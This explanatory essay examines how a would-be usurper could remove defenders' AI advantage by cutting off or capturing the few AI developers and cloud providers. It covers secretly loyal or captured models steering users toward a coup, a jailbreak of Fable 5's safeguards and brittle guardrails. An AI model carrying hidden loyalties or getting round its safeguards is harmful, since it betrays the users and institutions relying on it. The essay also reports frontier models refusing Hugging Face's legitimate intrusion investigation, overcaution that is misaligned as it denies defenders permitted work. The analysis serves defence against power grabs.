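# Defenders' reliance on AI developers and cloud providers as a point a usurper can capture

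## Why might defenders' access to AI decide whether a seizure of power succeeds?

A usurper is a person or small group trying to take or keep state power illegitimately. The defenders are the many separate people and institutions who would resist: courts, legislators, officials, loyal forces, companies, journalists and citizens. Some researchers who study AI and political power think wide access to the best AI systems offers protection, because a usurper would then face opponents who are at least as well equipped. But most defenders use those systems as customers of a few companies. A usurper who shut down or took over those companies early might remove the protection for everyone at once.

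In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes two common forms of seizing power. In a military coup, officers send troops to occupy important buildings and announce that they are in charge. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the power of the courts and legislature to restrain him, sometimes over years, as in Davidson's example of Venezuela. Drawing on a book by Naunihal Singh, Davidson argues that a military coup succeeds when members of the armed forces come to expect it to, because few of them want to end up on the losing side. Most may dislike the new ruler and still submit because each thinks the others have accepted him.

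Military coups have succeeded with very few soldiers. Sixty deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to figures in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The rest of the army may stay out because of fear, sympathy with the plotters, or confusion about what is happening, and AI could probably help defenders most by reducing the confusion. An executive coup leaves defenders more time and depends more on law and tactics. In that case, a capable model could find the flaw in a decree, or search a court's computer network for weaknesses before an intruder finds them.

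### From a defender's question to a data centre and back

Suppose a clerk at a constitutional court wants to know whether an emergency decree goes further than the statute it cites. The clerk pastes both texts into a program on an office computer. The program sends them over the internet, with a code that identifies the court's account, to an AI provider, which is either the developer that made the model or a cloud company that runs it. The request arrives through the provider's API (application programming interface), which customers use to send requests to a model running on the provider's machines.

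Software there checks the account, often screens the text for forbidden uses, and then passes it to specialised chips in a data centre. The chips hold the trained model's weights, the enormous set of numbers that make it up, and use them to compute an answer a fragment at a time. This computation is called inference. Training, which takes much longer, produced the weights beforehand. The answer travels back to the office computer, usually within seconds or minutes.

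Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough hardware could run it without the provider, but the companies behind most frontier models, the most capable at a given time, keep the weights to themselves. The weights stay in the data centre, and a court that uses the model has only an account. The court's access lasts as long as the provider is willing and legally free to serve it, the network carries its requests and the data centre keeps running. A provider can therefore become a chokepoint, a place in a network that most users must pass through and that one actor can close.

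### The case for spreading access

Forethought considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategic planning, persuasion, weapons development and hacking. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see three ways such systems would make coups easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that obeys one person. Someone at an AI developer could give the systems a secret loyalty that outsiders fail to detect. And a few people could gain exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

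The danger is that a small group gains exclusive access to the strongest AI. Forethought argues that if everyone had the strongest capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors "could keep each other in check". But Forethought expects access to narrow. Rising costs may leave fewer developers at the frontier, a government may merge the remaining ones into a single project, and a chief executive or senior official at each developer may demand a version without restrictions. Even a short lead could matter a great deal. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates.

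On AXRP, Filan asked Davidson why, when someone uses powerful AI to do harm, other people would not use powerful AI to stop it. They agreed that, under exclusive access, the reason is that the others have worse AI. Davidson also said that a group inside the executive gains most if it controls powerful AI and can keep similar AI from its opponents.

Defenders' access to AI matters most while a usurper still needs human staff and soldiers to go along with him, because people who still work inside an institution can bring their own AI to the job. Better AI would not help defenders against a president who commands armed robots that obey only him. Davidson pointed out that a legislator with a superior model would have no way to install it on those robots, because the government controls the hardware.

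Forethought recommends that developers share capabilities with many independent parties. Capabilities for strategy and general intellectual work would ideally go to the public. Those too dangerous to release publicly would go to staff across the AI projects, outside auditors and oversight bodies, and the legislature as well as the executive. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar in December 2025, reports the same enthusiasm for giving several branches of government the best systems. Forethought also wants governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and warns that contractors that look separate still share a single point of failure if they all build on one developer's AI.

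Forethought admits "a real risk that a powerful leader could remove many of these mitigations". 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, acknowledges the same risk in *Extreme power concentration*, its survey of the problem. Forethought still thinks the measures are worthwhile. A government cannot rewrite a company's terms of service by itself, and powerful people may defend arrangements that give them influence. Many potential usurpers may also be opportunists who would try only if they saw an easy opening.

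These are good reasons to expect that a leader would find it slow and difficult to dismantle safeguards through ordinary politics. They are weaker against someone who has already decided to seize power and moves against the provider in the first hours. A contract that the government cannot amend does not keep a data centre running. Giving defenders an account with a provider follows the advice to share capabilities, but they lose those capabilities if the provider stops serving them.

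### Why the usurper might have the weaker model

Wide access to AI favours defenders only if the usurper has to use weaker models. The usual reason to expect this is that the best models would refuse to help with a coup. Forethought wants developers to train their models to refuse such requests, and to log and review how people use them.

He could download an open-weight model, which anyone can obtain and run, but such models have trailed the best closed ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to get through, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the exercise once in ten attempts,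 while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

A usurper could also steal a frontier model's weights. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that authorities would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made further copies of leaked weights. A stolen model might match the best models available when it was taken, but the usurper would not receive later versions.

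The defenders' remaining option is to train their own model, but a ministry or company that does this will normally lag behind the leading developers because frontier models cost so much. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) observes that the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that build them. A usurper in charge of a leading developer would therefore start ahead of the defenders and would not need to remove any lead of theirs.

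Even for an outsider, the expected lag depends on AI models refusing to help, and refusals vary widely. The safety organisation FAR.AI tested several companies' safeguards for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that some held up well while others failed quickly and cheaply, so a usurper refused by one frontier model might find another that helps him. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) calls model guardrails "notoriously brittle" and says open models are not far behind closed ones.

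Refusals can also block defenders. Forethought points out that defensive uses of AI may look much like offensive ones, since finding a weakness comes before repairing it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating an intrusion into its own systems when frontier models behind commercial APIs refused to help because the evidence contained real attack commands. The company finished the work with a model on its own machines. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the assessors had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the gap they found is probably larger than the advantage an ordinary customer would get from using a closed model for security work.

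Defenders' advantage is therefore plausible, but the case for it has real gaps, and nobody has observed it deciding a coup. People who object to relying on providers accept that the advantage exists but question how long it would last.

### Cut-off and capture

One way a usurper could act against a provider is to cut off defenders' access to its models. Access can also end without a usurper's involvement. In June 2026, for instance, a US export-control order led the developer Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for all customers, who lost access immediately, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

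A usurper captures a provider by gaining control of it. He might then deny defenders service, monitor what they ask, or keep the model for himself. In a hypothetical example from Forethought, military officers come to rely on a single AI system for strategic advice, and whoever controls it could instruct every copy to simultaneously advise them to support a coup.

Capturing a provider's AI service gives a usurper more than cutting off defenders' access to it, but it also requires more. Defenders may go on trusting a captured service, whereas they will notice at once if the service stops. To capture it, the usurper needs working machines and either the cooperation of people who know how to run them or some hidden control over the model. A cut-off needs no loyal engineers and can succeed even if every employee of the provider opposes him. A usurper who already runs a capable model needs only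 the cut-off, but one without a capable model may want capture so that he can use the provider's.

### The objection as four premises

The claim that a usurper could remove defenders' AI advantage at one stroke rests on four premises:

1. Defenders' advantage needs continuing access to frontier models.
2. That access runs through few providers.
3. A usurper can close or capture those providers early, before defenders have used their advantage to stop him.
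4. The fallback model, the best one defenders can still use after a cut-off, is no better than the usurper's own.

Let *D* be the ability of the models that defenders reach through providers, *U* that of the usurper's model and *F* that of the fallback. Defenders begin with a lead of *D* − *U*. After a cut-off their lead is *F* − *U*, which is zero or less by the last premise. The usurper has gained by leaving his opponents with worse models, without improving his own. A single number is a crude measure of a model that may be good at law and poor at hacking, but the cut-off clearly reduces the defenders' lead.

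If all four premises hold, courts, newspapers and loyal officers lose their lead at the same time, although they may share no other weakness that an attacker could exploit. They still have their numbers, their legal authority and whatever force stays loyal, so the usurper has not yet won. But wide access to AI can't be relied on as a main check on him, because he could switch it off.

All four premises must hold for the loss to be complete. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be about 24 per cent. The combined figure should be somewhat higher because the premises are not independent, since a small number of providers also makes early closure easier. The premises can also hold to different degrees, and it matters what remains when one of them fails.

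Continuing access may matter less than the argument assumes, because defenders keep the benefits of work they have already done with AI. A weakness that a court's technicians repaired last month stays repaired, and a printed plan for where the legislature meets in an emergency remains usable. Forethought recommends early work of this kind, with powerful hacking abilities used first to secure governments, AI developers and essential infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski add that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, and much of the work of fixing them requires no frontier model. Analysis of events as they unfold is harder to prepare in advance, because defenders cannot ask AI about a decree that does not exist yet.

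If defenders get AI through many independent providers, the usurper has to control more companies to cut them all off, and some defenders will probably keep their service. The defenders' overall advantage from AI still shrinks, and which of them keep access becomes a matter of luck. For example, a newspaper might still have a frontier model after the supreme court has lost access.

How quickly a usurper can cut off defenders' access to AI matters most in a fast coup. If the officers who might resist decide within the first day, a cut-off that takes three days comes too late to influence them. In an executive coup that lasts for years, a three-day delay would hardly matter, though the usurper's actions over those years might also provoke the providers to resist.

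How the defenders' fallback compares with the usurper's model depends on where he got that model. If he runs the best open-weight model, defenders who have prepared and have suitable hardware can run the same one, so they lose their lead but match him. If he relies on an in-house model worse than the best open-weight one, they keep a smaller lead even after losing access to every provider. He gains the lead only if he has access to a better model that they cannot get, such as through stolen frontier weights or a captured provider that still serves him.

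## How few companies stand between defenders and frontier AI?

A court clerk who sends a question to a frontier model depends on several companies. One trained the model, another usually owns the machines it runs on, and others made the chips, carry the traffic or check the account. Access may depend on only a few providers at some of these layers but not at others.

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each stage of AI production as of July 2026.

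| Layer | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one company) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

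By these figures, the layers that defenders deal with directly are the least concentrated. But defenders probably depend on fewer companies than the figures for those two layers suggest.

### Developers and cloud companies

The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers use many developers' models through one account. Its customers are therefore already set up to switch easily, and in July 2026 about 66 per cent of their activity went to Chinese open-weight models. A defender who needs a frontier model has less choice. Woodward and Rogoyski give four examples of frontier systems: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. If customers split equally among those four, the index would be 2,500.

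All four developers are American. Akimitsu also calculated the index by country, counting the frontier models that each country's organisations released. It rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, which is higher than it would be if two countries had each released half the models. A usurper in Washington would have jurisdiction over all four developers. In most other countries, a usurper would have to block the companies' traffic at the border, because their headquarters and machines are abroad.

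A journalist can open an account with a second developer in minutes. An institution needs longer because it has fitted its data, working routines, security procedures and staff skills to one company's products (Marciniak 2026, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*). Nobody seems to have measured how long such a move takes, but a court with strict rules on confidential papers might well need months to approve a new supplier. If a coup will be settled within a day, an alternative supplier is useful only if defenders already have a working account with it.

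The cloud figure covers ordinary computing as well as AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the computing power of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* ranks Google first, with around a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and depend almost entirely on the five companies, Epoch AI notes. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in its Sovereign AI Index of April 2026 that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems.

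Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google divides its chips among its own AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers who rent them. Google's share of the world's chips, a quarter, may therefore differ from the share of defenders' access it provides.

Customers can also reach some models through several clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, as available from Anthropic and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A ministry that lost its Amazon service could reach the same model through Google if it had an account there. This helps if a cloud company fails or the usurper takes control of it, but not if Anthropic withdraws the model, which would end access through all four providers.

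### Data centres, chips and accounts

There are more AI data centers than companies that own them. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic and which could draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Tennessee followed with 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, with 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

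Closing one such site would badly hurt its main user but would not end defenders' access to AI. A developer with spare chips elsewhere can redirect requests by itself, and customers might notice only slower answers. The danger is greater if a developer serves most of its customers from a few places, and developers publish little about how widely their serving capacity is spread.

Chips come from far fewer companies. Nvidia supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run models, and factories in Taiwan make 92 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. But chips already in data centres keep working if their maker stops deliveries. Akimitsu argues that the threat at these stages is losing the input altogether, because a higher price for it barely changes the cost of the finished product. Losing chip supplies would affect defenders only after months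 or years, as machines wore out and newer models needed more computing power. It could weaken them during a long executive coup, but it would not help officers who need to seize power overnight.

The account system works much faster. Each developer or cloud company decides which accounts may use which models, and its software applies that decision to every request. Anthropic, for example, requires customers to let it keep records of their use of its most capable models. If a customer has switched record-keeping off and has no exemption, its requests return an error, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. The same rule applies on the other companies' clouds. A single company's decision about accounts can therefore block access to every data centre that runs the model.

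Requests must also cross the public internet, and in many countries a few telecommunications companies carry most of the traffic. A defender with accounts at four developers still has only one way to reach them if every request leaves the building on the same line.

### One company in several layers

AI companies are less independent of one another than their separate brands suggest. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, hosts its models and sells them inside its own products. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer and also invests in several of them. In February 2026 the press reported that Nvidia was close to putting about $20 billion into OpenAI, after an earlier letter of intent for up to $100 billion. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) includes both cases and used a language model to extract business ties from more than 13,000 public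 documents.

Cen and colleagues found that Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were the best-connected of several thousand organisations. However, their search started from 36 model providers, which was bound to make large developers and their partners appear central, and it didn't capture private contracts. The direction of the ties is more informative, and Cen and colleagues measured it by scoring organisations higher the more they supply others and lower the more they receive. Public bodies that might resist a usurper are almost purely customers by this measure. US federal agencies scored −0.70 and the US military −0.67, among the lowest of all, while the chipmaker TSMC scored 1.60.

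AI developers can also depend on data centres owned by their rivals. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, owns the Colossus 1 data centre, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic, which makes Claude, as the user. If a newspaper paid for both Grok and Claude as a precaution, a raid on SpaceXAI could still affect both.

A business partner with such ties can cause trouble for an AI developer. On 12 June 2026, Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, told senior White House officials about a way to bypass the safeguards on one of them, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). The export-control order that shut down Anthropic's two best models followed.

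The overlaps have some benefits for defenders. A developer that rents from several clouds is harder to shut down than one that relies on a single provider, and a cloud company with billions invested in a developer has a strong reason to keep it running. By April 2026 Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI was also distributing its models through Google's cloud. Such arrangements protect better against accidents and commercial disputes than against a government with power over all the partners.

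### Weaponised interdependence

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published a theory of why governments are drawn to hubs like these. They argued that global networks for money and information grow unevenly until most connections run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it as a weapon in two ways. It can deny its adversaries access to the network (the "chokepoint effect") or gather information from whatever passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect").

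Governments have used SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international payments, both to gather information and to cut off access. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

AI providers fit the theory well. Customers in many countries send their questions to a handful of companies, which can refuse to serve them and can often read what they send. The main difference is that Farrell and Newman wrote about states putting pressure on other states, whereas a usurper would use the hub against institutions in his own country. Their theory also treats domestic law as a limit on what a government may do with the hubs on its territory. That limit is less reliable in a seizure of power, because the courts that would enforce it are among the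 customers who may lose service.

Once a usurper cuts off a court or other defender from an AI service, he learns nothing more from its questions. He might therefore leave the service running for defenders whose plans he wants to know, and cut off only those whose use of AI is hurting him.

### What control of a provider allows

A provider under a usurper's control can refuse service outright, to everyone or to chosen accounts. It can also slow the service down. Providers already limit how many requests an account may send. With a lower limit, a newsroom's model would still work but couldn't get through a leaked archive before the deadline, and staff might blame the delay on heavy traffic.

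Substituting a weaker model is harder to notice. Anthropic gave a small demonstration of this on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page safety document disclosing that the company would not tell users when it weakened the model's help with building advanced AI. The software developer Simon Willison drew attention to the statement that the safeguards would "limit effectiveness" without notice.

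Affected requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that, after an outcry among AI researchers, Anthropic apologised the next day and promised that users would see every such switch. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusal. The restriction covered a narrow kind of work unrelated to politics, but users still learned of it from the company's own document, not from the quality of their answers. A usurper would publish no such document, and a legislator's staff might mistake a poor analysis for the best that AI could do.

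A usurper who controls a provider can also read what defenders ask its models. Before Fable 5, some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic kept no record of their requests. For Fable 5 and its successors, Anthropic requires customers to let it keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days, on every cloud that offers the models. It then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them longer. Anthropic says it needs the records because serious misuse may be spread over many sessions and accounts, and software that checks one request at a time would miss it. The change did not affect private users, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

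A usurper who captured the provider could learn from a month of stored requests which decrees a court's lawyers were studying and which weaknesses officials had found in their own networks. Many regulated businesses also disliked the rule. In September, nearly three months after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic announced an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software still scans for misuse and sends its warnings to the customer. OpenAI had introduced a similar arrangement a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

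Keeping the records elsewhere protects past requests better than future ones. A model normally has to process a request in readable form, so whoever controls the machines could start copying new requests even if the contract prohibited it.

### Project Glasswing and the choice of customers

A developer can also choose who gets its best model. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic instead offered it to selected organisations for defensive use, under a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100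 million in free use.

The results make a good case for the programme. By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, so early access gave defenders time to fix flaws before then. Bruce Schneier and David Lie, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), agree that starting with the largest software makers was sensible.

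Such repairs would remain in place after a cut-off, and they also protect those who never had access, such as a court that installs the corrected operating system. But the benefit arrives slowly because partners were finding flaws faster than anyone could check and fix them.

Schneier and Lie nevertheless object that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. They expect Mythos to be weakest on unusual software, such as industrial controls and regional banking systems, where an attacker who knows the field could get more out of it than Anthropic's engineers could. They also think fifty companies can't replace the expertise of the whole research community. No court, legislature or newspaper was among the launch partners, and Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, want workers and watchdogs to have a say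 as well.

Public bodies also had to ask for access. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that US agencies wrote to the White House budget office to ask whether they could use Mythos, while officials discussed terms with Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency was still negotiating access in June.

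The government also influenced which organisations got access. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies in the spring, the White House opposed it on security grounds, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials reportedly also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power, which the company disputed in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). In June, after weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, a wider expansion than it had first proposed. But a president who wanted to keep a capable model from his opponents might be able to do so by pressuring the company to deny them access, without seizing anything.

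Anthropic has since widened and formalized access. From October 2026, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access, and the company has suggested that an independent body might eventually run work of this kind. Anthropic's control over the capability was also incomplete. Schneier and Lie note that the security company Aisle reproduced many of the published Mythos findings with smaller public models, and that OpenAI was also holding back a cyber model. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its type, but warns that less friendly companies could use the precedent to control who gets AI and what answers they receive.

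The favourable reading of Glasswing is right about repairs already made, and the critical reading is right about new work. In the spring of 2026, defenders who wanted the strongest cyber models could ask only one or two companies for them. Most of these defenders had no access, so a usurper could not have taken it away.

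## Can a government order switch off a frontier model?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent the company an export-control letter, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

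The order was a national security measure by a sitting government, and nobody was trying to seize power. It is evidence only of how fast an order can end access to a frontier model and who regains access. On those points, it is the closest real test so far of the premise that a usurper could shut down AI providers before defenders had used their models to stop him.

### The letter of 12 June

The dispute began when security researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. About 24 hours of hurried exchanges followed, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

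Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that from then on Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere. In principle, Americans could keep using both models, but the requirement covered a Canadian in Toronto, a Canadian visiting Chicago and Anthropic's foreign employees.

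The order took effect immediately, and the law firm HSF Kramer reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fortune published the news by 12:25 on Saturday morning (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), so the whole process took no more than about seven hours.

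Anthropic obeyed an order it thought was wrong. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the episode a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new frontier releases. Anthropic's own staff turned the models off because they accepted that the law required it, so the government did not need an ally inside the company or an officer at a data centre.

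An American court with a Fable 5 account would have lost it that evening, although the letter did not restrict Americans. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can sort customers by nationality, a similar order in future might leave Americans connected. The same records would also help a hostile government cut off particular groups without interrupting everyone else's service.

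### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks thought the jailbreak could give users a working cyber weapon. He presented the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

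Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration, the model found minor flaws that were already known. Before the launch, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

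Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more detail on 30 June, after the company had reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

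Those tests are the best public evidence on the dispute, and they favour Anthropic. But Anthropic ran them on its own product, and Rasser still found the technical details of Amazon's claim unclear in late July. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. Kahn quotes critics who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release.

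When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he said the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reports. Outsiders could not tell from this what the danger had been. Some suspected retaliation, since the Pentagon was already trying to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a California judge ruled the exclusion unlawful in August, while Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a split appeals panel let it go ahead.

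Anthropic complied with the order and switched off the models on Friday night, before the government had to prove its technical case. It published its comparison with other models two and a half weeks later. A usurper who invented a security threat could expect a similar delay between the shutdown and the publication of such a comparison.

### How export law reached a running model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the regulations and decides which exports need a licence. The bureau normally adds a new restriction by publishing a rule, and it may have to invite public comment first, which takes time.

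The bureau can act faster by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells the exporter that it now needs a licence for a particular product, customer or use. The requirement takes effect as soon as the letter arrives. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the government keeps these letters private and has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia received some as recently as 2025. The Anthropic letter was broader than any before it, covering every foreigner rather than particular buyers or countries.

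It could also cover foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If an American company shows a controlled chip design to a French engineer in its Seattle office, the law treats the company as having exported the design to France. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, but Rozenshtein points out that it could still have kept some of Anthropic's researchers away from the model just when the company needed them to repair its safeguards.

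Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The 2018 act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm's lawyers knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

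An official with these powers can impose a licence requirement in an afternoon, without a vote or a hearing, and the customers who lose service may never see its text.

### Is using a model an export?

Export law was written for things that move, so whether it applies to a model that stays on its developer's machines depends on what the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein separately considers the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model.

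The weights are the easiest case because a company could send them abroad like any other technical file. Customers who use a model through an API never receive its weights, so a control on weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but not its foreign customers.

A model's answers are a harder case. The regulations define technology broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so if Fable 5 explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, that explanation might be an export. That would be a reason to block dangerous answers. But to block every answer to every foreigner, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

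The letter's most far-reaching step was to treat access itself as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had concluded instead that a foreigner who uses software on an American company's servers receives no export as long as the company transfers no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote use of controlled technology under export law. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked that power.

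There is a practical case for the government's view, because a foreign intelligence service that can put unlimited questions to a hacking model has most of what it wants, even without a copy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) used similar reasoning about chips in November, when it warned that foreign companies could get round export restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. But the new rule requires licences for chips that go to data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this as a control on how the chips' buyers use them. The rule does not settle whether a question to a hosted model is an export.

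A court might have settled the question in June. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the government over its loss of Fable 5 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion argued that no statute gave the department this power. It relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had applied that doctrine in February when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs.

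Legion filed its suit on 23 June, eleven days after the letter, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic negotiated and never challenged the order in court. HSF Kramer's lawyers suggest that other companies in the same position may also do better by cooperating. In late July Rasser still described the law as unsettled. So an order with a doubtful legal basis kept two frontier models off the market until the government chose to end it. Winning such a case a month later would help defenders only if the coup were slow and the usurper still obeyed judges.

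### What customers lost and kept

Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost access along with Anthropic's direct customers, because the licence requirement applied to the developer. When the controls ended, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first and promised to restore it on the three clouds as quickly as it could. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and government users in allied countries had lost access without warning and had no remedy in their contracts.

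But Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, as did GPT-5.5 and the other rival models. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. A newspaper that lost Fable 5 on Friday evening could have switched to Opus 4.8 that night through the same account.

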